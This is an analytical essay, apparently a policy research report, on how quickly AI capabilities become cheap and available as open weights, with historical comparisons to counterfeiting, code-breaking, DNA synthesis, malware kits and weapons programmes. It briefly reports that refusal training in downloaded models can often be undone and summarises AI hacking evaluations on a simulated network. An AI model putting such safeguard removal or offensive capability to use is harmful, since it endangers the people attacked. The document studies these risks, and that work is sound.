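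A compute barrier should be judged by the price of the cheapest adequate option, since a misuser has no reason to buy the average model. This favours the two studies of test costs, and a yearly price drop by a factor of somewhere between 5 and 13 for fairly recent capabilities. The lower end is the safer estimate for anyone who has to rely on open-weight models.

### What makes a fixed score cheaper

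Gundlach and colleagues split the fall into three causes. Chips at a given level of performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which is a factor of 1.43. To isolate the effect of competition, they compared open-weight models with the whole market. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a faster fall among other models suggests shrinking profit margins. Whatever is left counts as algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data and model designs that use only part of the network for each token. For the two tests with enough data, the factors multiply as follows:

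- Science: 1.43 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3
- Mathematics: 1.43 (chips) × 3.3 (algorithms) × 2.5 (competition) ≈ 11.7

The algorithmic factor is nearly the same for science and mathematics, and almost all the difference between the two comes from competition. A home user pays for hardware and electricity, and so gains nothing when a company accepts a smaller margin. The relevant factor at home is therefore closer to 1.43 × 3.2, or 4.6.

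It also partly answers a question Nils Lehr raised in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, about how much of the fall in prices reflects investors covering the AI companies' losses. If much of it does, prices could go back up. But subsidies can't explain much of the fall in costs for someone running downloaded weights on their own machine, and the prices of open-weight models, which come closest to that person's costs, are still falling more than fourfold a year.

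Higher graphics card prices would slow the decline in costs for home users, but only modestly. If the price of a card doubled, improvements in chips alone would take almost two years to offset the increase. With costs falling 4.6-fold a year, it would take between five and six months, because better models would soon do the same work on a cheaper card. Someone who already owns a gaming computer would not have to pay the higher price, and someone who doesn't could rent a card by the hour.

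The cost of training an image-recognition model to a fixed accuracy fell almost fourfold a year. Training costs for language models are harder to track because developers often train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, the amount of training data per parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had 20 times as much data per parameter as recommended by the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for spending a training budget efficiently. The extra data are inefficient by that rule, but they help people who later download the model, since a small model with long training can do the work of a larger one that wouldn't fit on their machine.

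None of these three price studies covers image generators. Zhu excludes image, audio and video, and the other two use benchmarks in mathematics, science, software and games, so a 13-fold yearly fall in price can't be assumed for fake photographs. Such a fall would also make little practical difference, because customers of nudify websites already pay well under a dollar per picture, and that price has to cover much more than computing.

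### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The delay before a frontier capability becomes available for download is usually given in months. A four-month lag means that today's best open-weight model scores about as high as the best closed model did four months ago. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months. From January to May 2026 the average was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

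Single comparisons are much less certain than those averages. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. This is above GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of 158 for GPT-5.5, released within the same week. On these scores alone, the lag for Kimi K2.6 could be zero or eight months.

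The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that they lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, and can tune models to do well on widely reported tests. If open-weight developers do more of this, public scores make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. In that case, the private figure is the better estimate of the lag on new problems, which a misuser would mostly face.

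*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and reports a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The widest gap it reports is 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was narrowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, only a month later. Either DeepSeek-R1 closed most of the gap or the two sets of tests measure rather different things.

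All of these figures concern general ability. Hacking is the only hazardous ability with a public record of lags. The most detailed tests are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

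AISI also ran the models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the researchers estimate would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even then. So an open-weight model that is close behind on separate skills can be further behind at combining them. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

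In 2025 the same institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed, but it may since have stopped narrowing. By October 2026 the leading open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI found to be six to seven months behind on a similar index.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This sounds less favorable than the British result but is consistent with it. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and after jumps that large, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable.

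| Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General index, mid-2026 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
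| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack, mid-2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models lag as far behind on the harmless skills in the private benchmarks and the furniture test as they do on hazardous ones, which counts against the impression that hazardous abilities spread a little more slowly than general ones. A simpler explanation for that impression is that these models do best on familiar, widely published tests and fall further behind on anything unusual or long. The hacking figures are not a sound basis for estimating the lag in biology, where the models' knowledge may depend on quite different training data. AISI says that its results support no conclusions about other abilities.

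Whichever figure is right, a lag of a few months understates how much changes on the day a model's weights are released. The developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo. AISI's testers found that refusals hardly hindered them.

### From a data centre to one graphics card

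Epoch AI found a lag of a year or less for models small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card. It used four measures: two exams (GPQA and the broader MMLU), the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

Open-weight models of any size lag by three to four months, so the consumer estimate leaves roughly eight or nine months at most for developers to fit the same performance into a smaller model. That estimate dates from August 2025, and none of its four measures is private or tests a hazardous ability. If small models are like open-weight models in general, they will be further behind on long and unfamiliar tasks than on exams. In hacking, larger open-weight models already trail by up to seven months, so a model on a home graphics card would probably trail by more than a year, though no public test settles this.

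Being able to run a model on a home computer matters most to people who want privacy or want to avoid a hosting company's control. Someone who only wants an open-weight model without the original developer's restrictions can rent a server, so for them the compute barrier falls when the weights are released.

### What a benchmark price leaves out

An exam answer now costs four hundredths of a cent, so price is no longer an obstacle to anyone. Suppose a project involved ten questions as hard as those on the science exam, and a model got each one right three times in four. If the questions were independent, it would get all ten right about 6% of the time. A user would need around 18 attempts on average, costing about seven cents in total.

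But the user would also have to recognise the one attempt in which everything was correct. A marker does this for an exam, and a user can test software by running it, but checking a result in a laboratory may take weeks and considerable skill. A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, made the same point about business, where the cost of real work includes retries, checking and a person's sign-off. Mira expected that cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

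The price of running a model on hacking tasks is a closer estimate of the cost of misuse than the price of running it on exam questions. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, cost $15.17. In the same kind of comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. This 45-fold difference between models released five months apart is based on advertised prices and applies only to tasks easy enough for both to solve reliably. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro was again the cheapest, at $1.19 for a full run, but it made much less progress.

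In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, researchers had GLM-5.3 turn published security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. That is a lot of money for a teenager but very little for a criminal group. The price of having a model answer a science question doesn't show how much a complete task like this costs.

The newest capabilities, meanwhile, have become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their three tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because each improvement took larger models and longer reasoning. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles. On the science exam, about half of the apparent progress over time was associated with higher spending. Epoch AI has argued that users may not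 face such costs for long, because the price of any given level of performance falls quickly once a model has reached it. In mathematics, within about three months, a model that cost 10 cents to test could match one that had cost a dollar.

The cost of using the newest models has given defenders little protection against hacking. It could give them some time if only well-funded organisations could afford the most dangerous model when it was new. But almost anyone planning a serious attack could have afforded AISI's full runs against the simulated network, which used 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models available in February 2026.

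## Cost curves of earlier dual-use technologies

Detailed records of AI prices go back only a few years, which is too short a time to see what people do with a dangerous capability once it is cheap. Some older technologies have longer records. Colour printing, DNA sequencing and code-breaking hardware all became affordable for ordinary people, though far more slowly than AI is getting cheaper by Epoch AI's estimate. Software for attacking computers also became available to ordinary people, partly because it was leaked.

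Counterfeiting is the best-documented case of actual misuse, because Americans must hand suspected fakes to the US Secret Service, which sorts them by printing method. Within about ten years, home printers let amateurs counterfeit money, which had taken real skill for centuries. Fakes multiplied in Canada, but in the United States their share of the money in circulation stayed about as low as before.

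### How home printers replaced the engraver

Until the 1980s a counterfeiter needed a press, suitable paper and ink, and considerable artistic and technical skill. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) describes typical counterfeiters of that time as organised professionals and, occasionally, hostile states.

Colour copiers, which can be used to counterfeit banknotes, became cheaper from the mid-1980s. In 1985 only two companies sold them, at more than $40,000 each, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). The average price was $36,000 in 1987, and around 1992 one model sold for $13,500. Prices therefore fell about 1.2-fold a year, which is slow by the standards of AI.

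At that rate of 1.22-fold a year, the price of a $40,000 machine would take more than 16 years to fall to $1,500, reaching it in about 2001. But by 1993, anyone with a personal computer could add a reasonably good scanner for a few hundred dollars and a basic ink-jet printer for $1,000 or less. The cost of the equipment, excluding the computer, had dropped about 27-fold in eight years, or 1.5-fold a year, because a different, cheaper kind of machine had taken over. Ink-jet copies were generally worse than those from the big copiers, but they were good enough for some people to spend.

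The machines also took hardly any skill to operate. Before October 1992, the Secret Service had seen only a few notes from ink-jet printers. In the next nine months it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, worth a little over $300 each on average. In many of them, the counterfeiter had passed just one or two notes. Rohde and Wadsworth (1995) wrote in a police magazine article, *Curtailing Counterfeit Operations*, that a counterfeiter needed "neither skill nor advanced training", only access to the equipment.

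Measured from the copiers of 1985, the barrier to making a note good enough to fool a busy shop assistant therefore lasted seven to ten years. The barrier to making a very good fake remains. Supernotes, which counterfeiters print on the same kind of engraved plates as real dollars, accounted for only 2.5% of the value of fakes passed in the United States in 2005.

### How much counterfeiting followed

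Amateurs soon made up nearly all of the counterfeiters police caught. The U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006) reports that 29 of the printing operations shut down in fiscal year 1995, or 18.9%, used digital equipment. Ten years later, the number of operations shut down had roughly quadrupled to 611, and 598 of them, or 98%, used digital equipment.

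Digital fakes make up a lower share when notes are counted, because one professional press can print far more notes than hundreds of people with home printers. The National Research Council puts digital fakes at less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. The 1995 figure is hard to reconcile with the Council's earlier report, in which office copiers accounted for $6 million to $8 million of fakes in 1992, up from $1 million in 1990. Perhaps the later count left out copiers that weren't digital. In 2005, a decade after amateurs could print a passable note, professionals were still making almost half of the fakes found in the country.

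The value of fakes that Americans accepted as money did rise. But so did the amount of cash:

| Year | Fakes passed in the US | US notes in circulation | Fakes per $1 million in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $17.1 million | $268 billion | $64 |
| 2000 | $39.7 million | $564 billion | $70 |
| 2003 | $36.6 million | $690 billion | $53 |
| 2005 | $56.2 million | $759 billion | $74 |
| 2023 | $102 million | $2.3 trillion | $44 |

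The last column divides the Secret Service's totals by the cash outstanding at the end of each year, except for 1991, which uses the end of 1990. At least half of that cash is probably abroad, so fakes are more common inside the United States than these rates imply, but the trend should be about right. The rate hardly changed in the 1990s, even though counterfeiting came to require far less skill.

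Professional counterfeiting continued after home printers spread. In 2005, printing presses still produced about $25 million of the fake notes passed, more than the total for all methods in 1993. Printers and copiers produced another $31 million. But relative to the amount of cash in circulation, professional counterfeiting had shrunk, and amateur counterfeiting had roughly made up the difference.

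Harm didn't rise further partly because cheaper printers don't make counterfeit notes easier or safer to spend. Somebody still has to spend each note in person and risk arrest each time. The National Research Council describes the typical casual counterfeiter as a young adult, perhaps 18 years old, who makes a few notes at a time and spends them personally or through friends. Shops and banks catch most of these notes the first time anyone looks at them properly.

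Police found home-made counterfeits harder to intercept, however. In 1991 only about a quarter of the counterfeits produced in the United States reached circulation. Professionals had to print in bulk to recover their costs, and the Secret Service could often trace and seize large batches. The Council's figures for 2005 imply that about 80% of the home-made fakes recorded in the country had already been spent. Amateurs who print on demand have no stock for police to seize.

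### What the defenders did, and how long it took

The Council warned in 1985 that good colour copiers would spread within five years and could create "an intractable enforcement problem". It was right about the spread of copiers, and in 1993 it correctly identified the combination of scanner, computer and printer as the main threat. It was too pessimistic about the harm in the United States, but the government acted on its warnings, which may have helped to prevent that harm.

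The Treasury added the first new security features in 1990 and issued a redesigned $100 note in 1996, the first major change in almost seventy years. A flat scan misses some of the new features, such as the watermark and the colour-shifting ink, because they depend on how light passes through the paper or on the viewing angle.

The best measure of the effect comes from the Federal Reserve, which checks the notes banks deposit. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, found that suspected fakes fell from 56.7 per million $100 notes in 1996 to 21.1 in 2004 and 7.6 in 2023. Judson thinks more secure notes and public education explain at least part of the fall but can't separate them from other causes. Shops and commercial banks also remove most poor fakes, such as those made by teenagers with printers, before they reach the Federal Reserve, so the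 series mainly shows that good fakes became rarer.

The redesign held off the most capable counterfeiters for several years and amateurs for much longer. Supernotes in the new design first appear in the Treasury's totals in 2000, about four years after the real note. By 2005 they accounted for nearly all supernotes, and a wave of them had got through Peru's banking system. In 2007 the National Research Council expected casual counterfeiters to match graphics specialists within five to ten years. Yet in 2023 nearly 90% of the fakes in denominations of $20 and below were still of low quality, with little or no attempt to imitate the security features. Software had made the printed image easier to copy, but the notes no longer relied on it for protection.

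Central banks also tried to restore some of the difficulty of counterfeiting by changing the machines. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of major economies, authorised work on a system that stops computers from capturing or reproducing images of banknotes. It was ready by March 2004, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). That January, the trade publication GCN (2004) had reported that the technology was in Adobe's image software and many colour copiers. The banks had asked Adobe not to publicise it.

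Nobody seems to have measured how much this safeguard helped. The value of fakes passed in the United States rose from $43.6 million in 2004 to $56.2 million in 2005, with more than half of it from printers and copiers. The rise might have been steeper without the safeguard, and plenty of older equipment was still in use. But the safeguard arrived nearly two decades after the first warning, when people already had the printers it was meant for in their homes.

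### Canada had the same printers and a different result

Canadians could buy the same equipment at about the same prices. The number of fake notes passed there rose 26-fold, from 21,200 in 1992 to 552,700 in 2004. The Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting* attributes this rise to the computer revolution, since counterfeiters now made most fake notes with ink-jet printers and colour copiers.

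A small number of producers could still do a lot of damage, because the loss of trust spread well beyond the people they cheated. In July 2001, a single operation in Windsor, Ontario, put about 63,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. That was about four for every 10,000 genuine ones, but 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montreal soon put up signs refusing $100 notes. Five years later, many shops still wouldn't take $100 notes.

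The RCMP, Canada's national police force, recorded 470 fakes per million notes in 2004 and 133 in July 2007, as a more secure series replaced the old notes. The Council's 2007 report, citing an industry presentation, gives 1,000 per million for Canada, which is hard to reconcile with the police figures. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* credits the new notes, successful raids, stricter courts and better checking by shops. By 2021, after a switch to polymer notes, the rate had fallen to 7 per million, according to *Counterfeit currency*, an article in the police magazine Blue Line.

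Canada's experience therefore shows how bad amateur counterfeiting could get and how much a determined issuer could reduce it. It isn't a controlled comparison with the United States. Before 1996, American notes had fewer protections than those of many other rich countries, so better design alone can't explain why the United States avoided a similar surge.

Defending Canada's banknotes against counterfeiting cost more than the counterfeits did. The Bank of Canada's yearly spending on currency rose from $66 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2006, when it was issuing new notes. Passed counterfeits peaked at $12.9 million in face value. The spending makes sense only because the bank was protecting confidence in all of its notes.

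Counterfeiting later rose again, from 16,445 fakes passed in 2015 to a provisional 42,175 in 2025, according to the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. In 2015, almost none of the fakes that police examined came from offset presses, which need specialised equipment and training. In 2025 about 60% did, though large seizures strongly affect that figure. The new notes seem to have shifted much of the counterfeiting back to professionals.

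### Code-breaking machines, DNA and attack kits

Encryption was much easier to defend. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, so an attacker trying every key had about 72 quadrillion to test. In 1997 volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found a key after several months. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. In 2006 researchers at two German universities built a somewhat slower machine for around $10,000. Adjusted for the difference in speed, the price of searching for keys fell about 1.4-fold a year between 1998 and 2006.

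By 2012, a website would find a key within about a day for around $200. For someone who needed only one key, the cost had fallen more than a thousandfold in 14 years, or about 1.7-fold a year. As with nudify websites, paying for a finished service removed both the skill and compute barriers.

Little documented crime followed, in good part because defenders could switch to longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys but adds work the user hardly notices. In 2001 the US government approved a replacement with keys of at least 128 bits. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the search by 2^72, or nearly five sextillion, which is more than any plausible fall in hardware prices could offset. Old equipment and old messages remained vulnerable. An attacker who had recorded a message encrypted under the old standard could still read it once the search became cheap.

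The cost of reading DNA fell much faster than the cost of writing it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a fall of about 1.8-fold a year. A made-to-order gene cost a few dollars per base, or letter, in the early 2000s and about ten cents per base in the late 2010s, a fall of about 1.3-fold a year.

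Researchers in New York State announced in 2002 that they had built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. No attack with a virus made this way became publicly known in the next two decades. Laypeople still lacked the laboratory skill to use cheap DNA, and people with both the skill and the wish to cause an epidemic are rare. Several large DNA suppliers agreed in 2009 to screen orders for dangerous sequences and to check customers. Because there were no known attacks before or after the agreement, nobody can tell from the record how much the screening has prevented.

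Computer attacks are the closest of these cases to generative AI, because the product is software. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. In 1992 a kit that assembled viruses from menus was circulating, and in 2001 a young Dutchman used a similar kit to make a worm, named after the tennis player Anna Kournikova, that spread around the world. So it took between four and thirteen years for beginners to be able to do what had once required an expert.

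List prices are a poor guide to the cost of cybercrime tools. Zeus, a kit for stealing bank logins, sold for $3,000 or more in 2010, but its source code leaked in May 2011 and became free to anyone. A yearly rate of decline can't describe that change, which is much more like the release of a model's weights than the slow fall in copier prices. Renting also became cheap. Webstresser, a site that knocked other websites offline for paying customers, charged from about 15 euros a month and had about 136,000 registered users when police closed it in 2018.

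This misuse is far larger in scale than any in the other records. A single ring that used Zeus had stolen about $70 million by the time the FBI announced arrests in 2010, which is more than a year's worth of counterfeit dollars. Defenders responded with software updates, traffic filtering and arrests, but nobody has a measure like the Federal Reserve's count to judge how well these worked. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026 added to an industry that already existed.

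| Technology | First expert demonstration | When a layperson could do it | Prices | Yearly fall | Misuse that followed | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying banknotes | Colour copiers, by 1985 | 1992 to 1995 | Over $40,000 (1985); about $1,500 (1993) | 1.5-fold | US: steady relative to cash. Canada: 26-fold rise, then a steep fall | Redesigned notes |
| Trying every 56-bit key | 1997 | About 2012, through a website | $250,000 (1998); $10,000 (2006) | 1.4-fold | Little documented | Longer keys |
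| Reading DNA | Draft human genome, 2001 | Mid-2010s, by ordering it | $95 million (2001); $500 (2022) | 1.8-fold | No known attacks | None aimed at the price |
| Writing DNA | Synthetic poliovirus, 2002 | Not yet, for a working virus | A few dollars a base (early 2000s); 10 cents (late 2010s) | About 1.3-fold | No known attacks | Screening of orders |
| Attack software | Morris worm, 1988 | 1992 to 2001 | $3,000 (2010); free (2011) | No steady rate | Very large | Updates, filtering, arrests |

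The yearly fall in price is a bad predictor of misuse in this table. DNA sequencing has the steepest steady decline in price and no known attacks. The price of colour printing fell more slowly, but it led to a crime wave in one country and not in its neighbour.

### How much of this applies to AI

Counterfeiters pay for paper and ink and take a risk with every note, whereas software costs nothing to copy, so one skilled person can equip everyone else. The National Research Council described an early form of this in 2007, warning that counterfeiters could share expertly prepared image files over the internet, though each of them still had to print and spend the notes. Some AI misuse has a similar last step, since a fraudster with a perfect fake voice still needs a victim who will transfer money. Sexual deepfakes need no cooperation from the victim, so the comparison with counterfeiting is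 too optimistic for them.

The successful defences also each had a single institution that controlled the thing under attack and could make it harder to copy or break. A central bank can change its notes, and a standards agency can retire a cipher. Many AI harms lack this kind of control. For example, no one can issue a person with a new face. Banks and software companies are in a better position, since banks can change how customers prove their identity and software companies can fix flaws in their programs.

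The other large difference is that the cost of running AI models appears to fall faster. The cost of copying a banknote took eight years to fall 27-fold. At the estimated rates of 5- to 13-fold a year, the cost of running AI models would fall that far in 15 months to two years. The United States took 11 years from the first warning to introduce the redesigned $100 note, and the safeguards in software took 19. That pace was fast enough for printers, but it would leave most AI capabilities without safeguards for years after they became cheap.

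Published prices may also mislead, because they are prices for legitimate buyers. They overstated the barrier for some people. An office worker could use the firm's $36,000 copier for free, and the Council noted that failing print shops were selling professional equipment for as little as a tenth of its original price. DNA prices can understate the barrier, because a supplier that screens its customers may refuse to sell to someone who has the money. The sequencing figures come from large, efficient centres, and an outsider setting up a laboratory would pay much more.

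The largest problem with these examples is selection bias. A technology has a long price record because it spread to many buyers. Capabilities that stayed difficult have no such record, so a sample like this one makes barriers look shorter-lived than they usually are.

Suppose there were ten dangerous capabilities. Four became easy after ten years each, and the other six are still difficult after forty. Someone who studied only the four would conclude that barriers last ten years, when more than half have lasted at least forty. Statisticians deal with this by keeping the six difficult cases in the sample and counting each as "at least forty years". Doing the same for real dangerous capabilities would require a complete list of them, which nobody has.

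Counterfeiting shows the same bias within one technology. We can track the price of making ink-jet notes over time because printers are consumer goods. The engraved plates and special paper needed for supernotes never went on general sale and were still largely limited to states after decades, so a history based only on cheap printers would leave them out.

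## Weapons programmes in which hands-on skill outlasted cost

The United States published an official account of its atomic bomb project in 1945, and anyone can read about dangerous microbes in a scientific library. Yet major powers took years to copy the bomb, and no terrorist group is known to have made a biological weapon that could kill thousands. Much of the difficulty lay in hands-on skills, which money and documents were slow to replace. The main counter-example is the uranium centrifuge, which small teams built without much money or outside help.

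### What the blueprints left out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, written instructions don't fully convey. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work.

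The first bomb designers had underestimated how hard the work would be. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the two sociologists' newspaper summary of their research, recounts that one physicist advised another not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, but their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

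Lack of skill doesn't fully explain these delays, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) gives two cases in which materials were less of a problem. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but this seems to have barely sped up its programme. The American laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two test devices still failed. They failed partly because Livermore's designers were deliberately trying something new. Dennis adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers at the height of the Cold War.

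An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s provides evidence on the other side. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they only had to produce a design on paper. They could also describe any test they wanted to run and have experienced bomb designers work out the result, which a real outsider could not have done.

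Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. A crude weapon, like a crude counterfeit banknote, is easier to make than a good one.

### Five biological weapons programmes

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that even bioweapons programmes that had gathered the necessary information and expertise often failed, because success also depended on less tangible things such as how they organised the work. She was disputing the assumption of many analysts that biological weapons would be easy and cheap to make because they need no rare metal. Her 2014 book of the same name compares five programmes and draws on interviews with people who worked in the two largest.

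| Programme | Length | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Large stocks of traditional agents; no weapon based on engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal that did not meet military needs |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
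| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

The Soviet programme had plenty of money and trained scientists, but it spread them across many sites. Its non-military part alone had 47 facilities, with major sites in Moscow, Leningrad, Siberia and Kazakhstan, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The work also had to stay secret after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and the authorities chose not to set up direct links between institutes. A team that had made something work in one laboratory therefore had little chance to show the people meant to produce it elsewhere. Moving work between sites brought long delays and repeated failures, as it did in the American programme.

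*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives more detail. The Soviet anthrax weapon was still under development at Sverdlovsk in 1979, when an accident there released some of the bacteria. Staff finished working out how to produce it only in the early 1980s, at a site in Kazakhstan. Managers punished failure, so some scientists faked their results. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a 20-year head start.

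Two of the reviewers doubted how much this proves. Alexander Montgomery argued that the Soviet programme was in such disarray that its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence of what a competent one could do. Jacques Hymans objected that the book never clearly defines success. The Sverdlovsk accident might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, even though the weapon was officially unfinished. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an agent becomes a weapon only when its makers can deliver it and cause mass casualties. That is a reasonable standard for an army, but a terrorist might settle for much less. South Africa's programme, which the book counts as a failure, supplied the assassination poisons it was set up to make.

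### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. The two programmes had the same leaders and need for secrecy, so they come close to a controlled comparison.

The cult's biological programme had a well-equipped laboratory of about 200 square metres and an extensive scientific library. The cult attempted several attacks with what the programme produced, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The programme lost some of its know-how when the work moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. The chemical programme did produce a lethal weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Members released it on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

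Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), for which researchers interviewed leading members, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). His comparison applies to trained chemists with written instructions, not to amateurs. One cult is also a very small sample, and its chemists may have been better at their jobs than its biologists.

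The skill barrier did not deter the cult either. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade it from pursuing biological weapons, and it eventually killed people by the route that did work. Beliefs about a barrier can also affect how many people try to get past it. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Aum's leader came to suspect that Americans had called them easy to make as a trick to waste terrorists' time.

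A skill barrier also doesn't stop people who already have the skill. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

### Is biology losing its skill requirement?

Synthetic biology, a field that emerged around 2000, aims to make living things easier to engineer. Some of its founders said this would let many more people do so, and security analysts believed them. In 2009 a group that included the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called the field a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Those who share their concern cite a series of viruses that researchers built from synthetic DNA.

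| Virus | Year | Who built it | What they no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 2002 | University virologists in New York State | A natural sample |
| phiX174, which infects bacteria | 2003 | The J. Craig Venter Institute, a leading genetics laboratory | A natural sample |
| 1918 influenza | 2005 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | A virus still in circulation |
| Horsepox | Disclosed 2016, published 2018 | Virologists in Canada | A virus still in circulation |

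The horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, was much larger than the earlier ones. *Synthesis of horsepox virus* (Berger, 2024) recounts that the Canadian team said the work had taken six months and only $100,000. The synthesis is strong evidence that restricting access to natural samples no longer protects against such viruses. It is much weaker evidence that the skill barrier has fallen, because professionals did the work in every case, and the $100,000 did not cover their years of training or setting up a laboratory.

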